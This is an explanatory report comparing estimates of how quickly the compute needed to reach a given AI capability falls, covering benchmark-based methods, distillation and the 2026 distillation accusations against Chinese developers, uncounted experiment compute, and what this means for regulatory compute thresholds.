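Nobody can check these forecasts against the published index, because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. The forecasts were based on version 3.0, which ended that same December, and by late September version 4.3 and its patches were in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis reported that the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 63 on the August version, so a small model would have had to outscore it to reach 65 on that scale.

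A fair test would require running the ten old benchmarks on models from 2026 that were trained with little compute. Artificial Analysis no longer reports results for the three benchmarks it dropped in January 2026, and it has replaced others with newer versions.

Even a proper score might not have settled the argument, because Shah's interval lies entirely inside Scher's, and any result between 6 × 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have fallen within both. Shah also expected the index to overstate catch-up, so the rate in that forecast was higher than Shah thought the underlying rate was.

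### Where the figure of 3 times a year comes from

The older figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They studied how well models predict text, which models learn to do in pre-training, the long first stage of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

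Halving every 8.4 months is a fall of 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. Rounding shortens the calculated time for a tenfold reduction from 28 months to 25. The interval around the estimate corresponds to a fall of between 1.8× and 6.3× a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6× and cites a 2024 study, so its figure should not count as new evidence about 2025 models.

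The true uncertainty is probably wider. Epoch AI reports that with updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. The original calculation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has worked on the same question, argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho, who co-wrote the study, says this could be a devastating rebuttal.

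A later paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), estimates about 3.5× using a different method. It compares training compute with the length of tasks that models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families can complete.

### Several answers from one set of scores

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate in several ways from their combined capability scores. Their main method writes a model's capability as

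C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is its training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the training method. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because models in one family share nearly the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for the models that set new capability records, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by

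e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year.

The result depends heavily on k. The rate is 5× with the value of k from the original LLaMA family and 20× with the value from Llama 3.1. The plausible range across the three families is 1× to 50×. Choosing the models with the highest b at each date, rather than the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from 6× to 9×.

Ho and colleagues' direct method is much closer to Scher's. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability and tracked how the least compute used in each band changed over time. The ten bands gave rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. Ho and colleagues consider these figures unreliable because each band has so few models. Scher objects that the main method has a worse shortage of models, since its value of k comes from only twelve.

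The bands are also 0.3 units wide, or about 7 ECI points, so a later model can count as a match while being almost 7 points weaker. By the paper's value of k, 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute, so a weaker match can make the compute needed appear to fall by almost that much. Scher's thresholds avoid this by requiring a later model to reach the full score, but they allow the first model to be much better than the threshold requires, as GPT-4 was at the 5-point threshold.

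A third approach, a single regression of capability on compute and date, gave 20×. Compute increased as methods improved, so the regression can't easily separate their effects on the scores.

### The falling price of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and October 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark by the price per token. For the best combinations of price and score, the cost fell by a factor of 5–10 a year.

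Part of that drop comes from competition and cheaper chips. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, because many companies can host them and so no host has much room to overprice. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a drop of about 3× a year.

This 3× matches the 2024 figure for pre-training mostly by coincidence, because the cost of running a model can fall while the cost of training it rises. This happens, for example, when a developer trains a small model on much more text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of the price decline to distillation, in which developers use ever stronger models to train smaller versions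 of them.

The price trend also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by 31× a year for the highest band of scores and by 1.7× a year for the lowest. An average of about 3× a year can therefore be wrong by a large factor for a particular level, even as an estimate of running costs.

### Differences of definition and differences of data

| Estimate | What falls | Yearly factor | Range |
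|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | pre-training compute for a given skill at predicting text | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | training compute for a given task length | 3.5 | |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | training compute for a given capability, at the capability frontier | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | least training compute within a band of capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |
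| Scher, median | least training compute for an index score | 16 | 2.1 to 30,000 |
| Scher, weighted mean | the same | 57 | |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running open-weight models, after hardware savings | 3 | 1.7 to 31 for all models, before that adjustment |

The 2.7× and 16× figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study excludes everything after pre-training, while benchmark scores also reflect instruction tuning, reasoning and tuning to the tests. The 2024 study's data also end in 2023, before reasoning models. A faster rate since then could come from the broader measure, a real acceleration or both, and comparing the two studies isn't enough to tell which.

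Estimates also differ in whether they include distilled models. Ho and colleagues leave them out of their main estimate because they want to know what the final training run contributes. Scher includes them because followers do learn from stronger models. The choice made little difference to the main method, which gave about 5× with distilled models and 6× without. However, developers seldom disclose distillation, so separating distilled models from the rest is unreliable.

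The direct method's 10× and Scher's 16× differ mostly because of their data. Both track the least compute needed to reach a fixed level over time, but they use different capability scores and models, and they group the models differently. The ranges are so wide that the two medians don't really disagree.

### Evidence from 2026

In a February 2026 Epoch AI review of the estimates, Anson Ho put the rate at about 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This is a judgement, not a new measurement. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of its work up to mid-September, lists no later estimate.

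Ho finds it hard to explain even a 10× fall in compute each year by better algorithms alone. At that rate, efficiency would have improved a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Better training data, including text written by other models, probably accounts for much of the gain.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example that suggests a slower rate. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The post suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better use of that hardware by 2.5, better learning methods by 5, and better data by 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7× a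 year. The breakdown is a guess, and the rate may differ for performance levels that models reached only recently.

Some experimental evidence suggests that efficiency gains depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, so most of that gain is extrapolated.

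If the most important methods are those that help more at larger scale, a single catch-up rate is misleading. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A follower training with little compute would benefit less from it than a leader, and the compute needed for a fixed level might fall more slowly as it got smaller.

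Differences between developers also complicate this calculation. In one version of its analysis, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that methods available to everyone improved efficiency 11-fold over the whole period it covers, and that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 186 times as efficient as models at the 10th. The least compute needed for a given score can therefore fall sharply when an efficient developer first releases a model at that level, even without a new invention.

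The strongest evidence against a fast rate comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the score that only the top 2% of open-weight models exceed for each amount of pre-training compute. If the compute needed for a given score is falling quickly, this top-2% score should keep rising. It stayed nearly stable from one period to the next on four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but clearly rose on hard mathematics problems.

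This doesn't rule out a rate of 16× a year. Most of the comparisons are between neighbouring quarters, and at that rate the compute needed only halves in three months, which might barely change the scores. The top 2% is also a less extreme group than the single record-setter Scher follows. But the result suggests that the rate depends on the subject, and that a rate measured on mathematics will be too high for tests of knowledge.

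The uncertainty is large enough to matter for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on restraining advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year and warns that regulators would have to keep lowering any compute threshold meant to catch dangerous models. If a capability now takes at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, a developer could reach it with 10²⁴ FLOP after 12 months at Ho's central rate. At the ends of his 80% interval, this would take seven months or more than three years.

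## Counting the compute that the training-run figure leaves out

A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP might still fail to match the earlier model, because compute estimates usually cover only the training of the released model. They leave out earlier experiments and failed runs, any stronger model whose answers the developer trained on, and the extra computation that some models use for each answer. Some also leave out reinforcement learning. A ratio between two such estimates can therefore overstate what a follower could do alone.

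### Three ways to catch up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower can try to invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap in capability only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

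Epoch AI doubts that followers will out-invent the leaders. A shortage of compute pushes followers towards designs that use less of it, but they also need compute to test whether an idea works at scale. The leaders also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information to go on. The team used about half as much training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, but its program scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Even a follower that knows exactly what to do must spend perhaps three months on a training run, and the leader keeps improving its models during that time. Leaders can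 also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because they have a stronger model to learn from and the leader doesn't.

### What distillation saves

Strictly, distillation means training a model on the probabilities a stronger model assigns to every possible next token. Most people also use the word for training on the stronger model's finished answers, which are usually all an outside customer can get.

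DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
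| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and the compute needed for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. This difference suggests that the reduction on any one benchmark is a poor guide to the reduction in general. MATH scores also understate how much worse the smaller models are. The 14-billion-parameter model is only 3.4 points behind R1 on MATH, but it gets more than twice as many problems wrong. The smallest model solves 84% of MATH, but on GPQA it scores less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

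The evidence from broader sets of tests is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving in tokens as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. But savings in tokens or parameters don't translate directly into savings in training FLOP, and the mini models do considerably worse on some other tests.

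From this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower nearly match the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

The distillation itself adds almost nothing to the follower's compute figure. The R1 data consisted of about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes

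6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

about 1/4,500 of the compute that went into Qwen2.5-32B. R1 itself took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Qwen2.5-32B, and none of that appears in the smaller model's total.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical evidence. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

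If Anthropic's counts are right, at least two of the companies had far more than the roughly 4 billion tokens that the R1 distillation needed. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion.

In July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that the two releases were only 15 days apart and joked that training a frontier model so fast would be a world record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The release dates used earlier put the gap at 37 days. Either gap would be too short to develop and train such a model from scratch, but a developer can add another model's answers late in training, and Moonshot could have used earlier versions of Claude. Xia's reply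 is therefore a good argument against Fable having shaped the whole model, but not against distillation in general. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations.

In September, several US agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use.

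The next day, Anthropic made a different accusation, that over ten days Moonshot had forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, given the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report, adds that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of something similar. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek had not answered a request for comment sent outside office hours. An Anthropic executive acknowledged that the company uses distillation to improve its own models, but objected to others doing it without permission. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

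Forwarding requests to Claude could also distort a lag measurement, because someone testing a model through its developer's service might unknowingly score Claude's answers instead. Testers can avoid this by downloading the model and running it themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

None of the accusations measures how much the models gained. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

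Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one project, university researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B. The documents show that the practice is common, but measuring its effect would require training the same model with and without the outputs of American models.

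### Experiments and failed runs

Developers also use compute to run small-scale experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute budgets went to the final training of released models. The figures for the two Chinese companies come partly from documents for their stock market listings. The last column is calculated from the other two.

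| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Z.ai spent about seven dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar it spent on final training runs. A newcomer that budgeted only for the final run would be badly short of money unless it could learn from others which methods work.

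Leaving out this spending doesn't change the ratio between two developers if both devote the same share of their total to final runs. If the shares differ, the ratio of total spending equals the final-run ratio times the follower's share divided by the leader's. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much in total, so the final-run ratio understates how much less MiniMax spent. The comparison can still overstate what MiniMax could have done alone, because the company may have needed fewer experiments after seeing what worked for others.

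The evidence for that explanation is weak. Z.ai is a follower too, yet its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. That is a lower limit, because the calculation removes the models' training cost but not the cost of the research behind them.

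These shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. But both Chinese companies spent much more on other R&D than on final runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that copying the leaders doesn't remove the need for experiments.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can explain how followers build models that reason well in many settings. Building such models typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so followers probably still have to create the practice tasks and do the training themselves.

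DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. R1's total is 4.0 × 10²⁴, so the later training seems to have added about a fifth. For its o1 figure, Epoch AI assumes that the later training added little. If it also added a fifth, o1 took 12 times as much compute as R1, rather than 10. Leaving out the later training makes little difference for that pair, but it would matter more for a model such as Grok 4, whose training used a lot of reinforcement learning.

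FLOP counts also understate the chip time that reinforcement learning needs. The model has to generate many answers to learn from, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. At the utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assume, the same number of operations takes roughly twice as much chip time as in pre-training.

A stronger model can contribute to this stage too. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria so the grades could serve as rewards in training. The compute Claude used for grading would not appear in DeepSeek's training total.

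### Longer answers instead of more training

A reasoning model can score higher by working longer on each answer, with no change to its parameters. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned first, with the same training compute in both cases.

DeepSeek-R1 is an example of how reasoning moves compute from training to use. It scored about 7 ECI points more than the original V3. Ho and colleagues found that 2.7 times as much training compute adds 4 points on average. At that rate, V3 would have needed about 5.8 times as much training compute to gain those points without reasoning. That would be 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the EU's threshold. Training R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.5 × 10²⁵ less.

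In return, R1 needs more computation for each answer. Suppose it writes 5,000 tokens per answer, as in the distillation data, and that the more heavily trained V3 would write 500. Both models have 37 billion active parameters, so at two operations per parameter for each token, the extra computation per answer is

2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 4,500 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

The extra computation per answer adds up to the saving in training after about 45 billion answers. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach that number in about six weeks. For someone who asks a thousand questions, the extra 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP is negligible.

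The calculation is rough, and it assumes that DeepSeek would have used the extra training compute to train on more text. If DeepSeek had trained a larger model instead, generating each token would have taken more compute, and R1's saving would have lasted longer.

### Whether to count distilled models

Researchers disagree about whether to count distilled models when measuring how fast compute requirements fall. Of the estimates compared earlier, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes them, while the main estimate by Ho and colleagues excludes them. Scher sees no principled reason to exclude help that developers will normally have, but concedes that it isn't always available. For example, Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

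Ho and colleagues are concerned that the compute used to train a teacher model or generate a large dataset could distort the relationship between capability and the compute in the final training run. Their approach is better suited to measuring how much training methods have improved, since a distilled model needs less compute only because someone trained a stronger model and gave others access to it.

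The two approaches measure different things. Suppose a frontier model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a follower matched it with 10²⁴ FLOP by training on its answers. Suppose also that the follower would have needed three times as much compute without those answers, which is consistent with Epoch AI's guess.

| Question | Compute to count (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a follower need if it can use the frontier model's answers? | 10²⁴ | 10 |
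| How much would it need without them? | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 |
| How much did it take to train both models? | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 |

The ratio of 10 is the relevant one for a regulator who wants to know who could soon build a model with a given capability, as long as the frontier model remains accessible. Someone asking what a developer could do without the frontier model needs the ratio of 3.3. Nobody can observe that ratio directly, because it depends on a training run that never happened. A published ratio could be of either kind, because developers seldom disclose whether they used distillation.

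The difference also gives a rough idea of what leaders could gain by keeping their best models private or limiting them to selected customers. Suppose followers lost a threefold saving in compute. If other improvements cut the compute they needed by 6× a year, which is Ho and colleagues' main estimate, they would take about seven months to make up for the loss. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because followers could still learn from older models.
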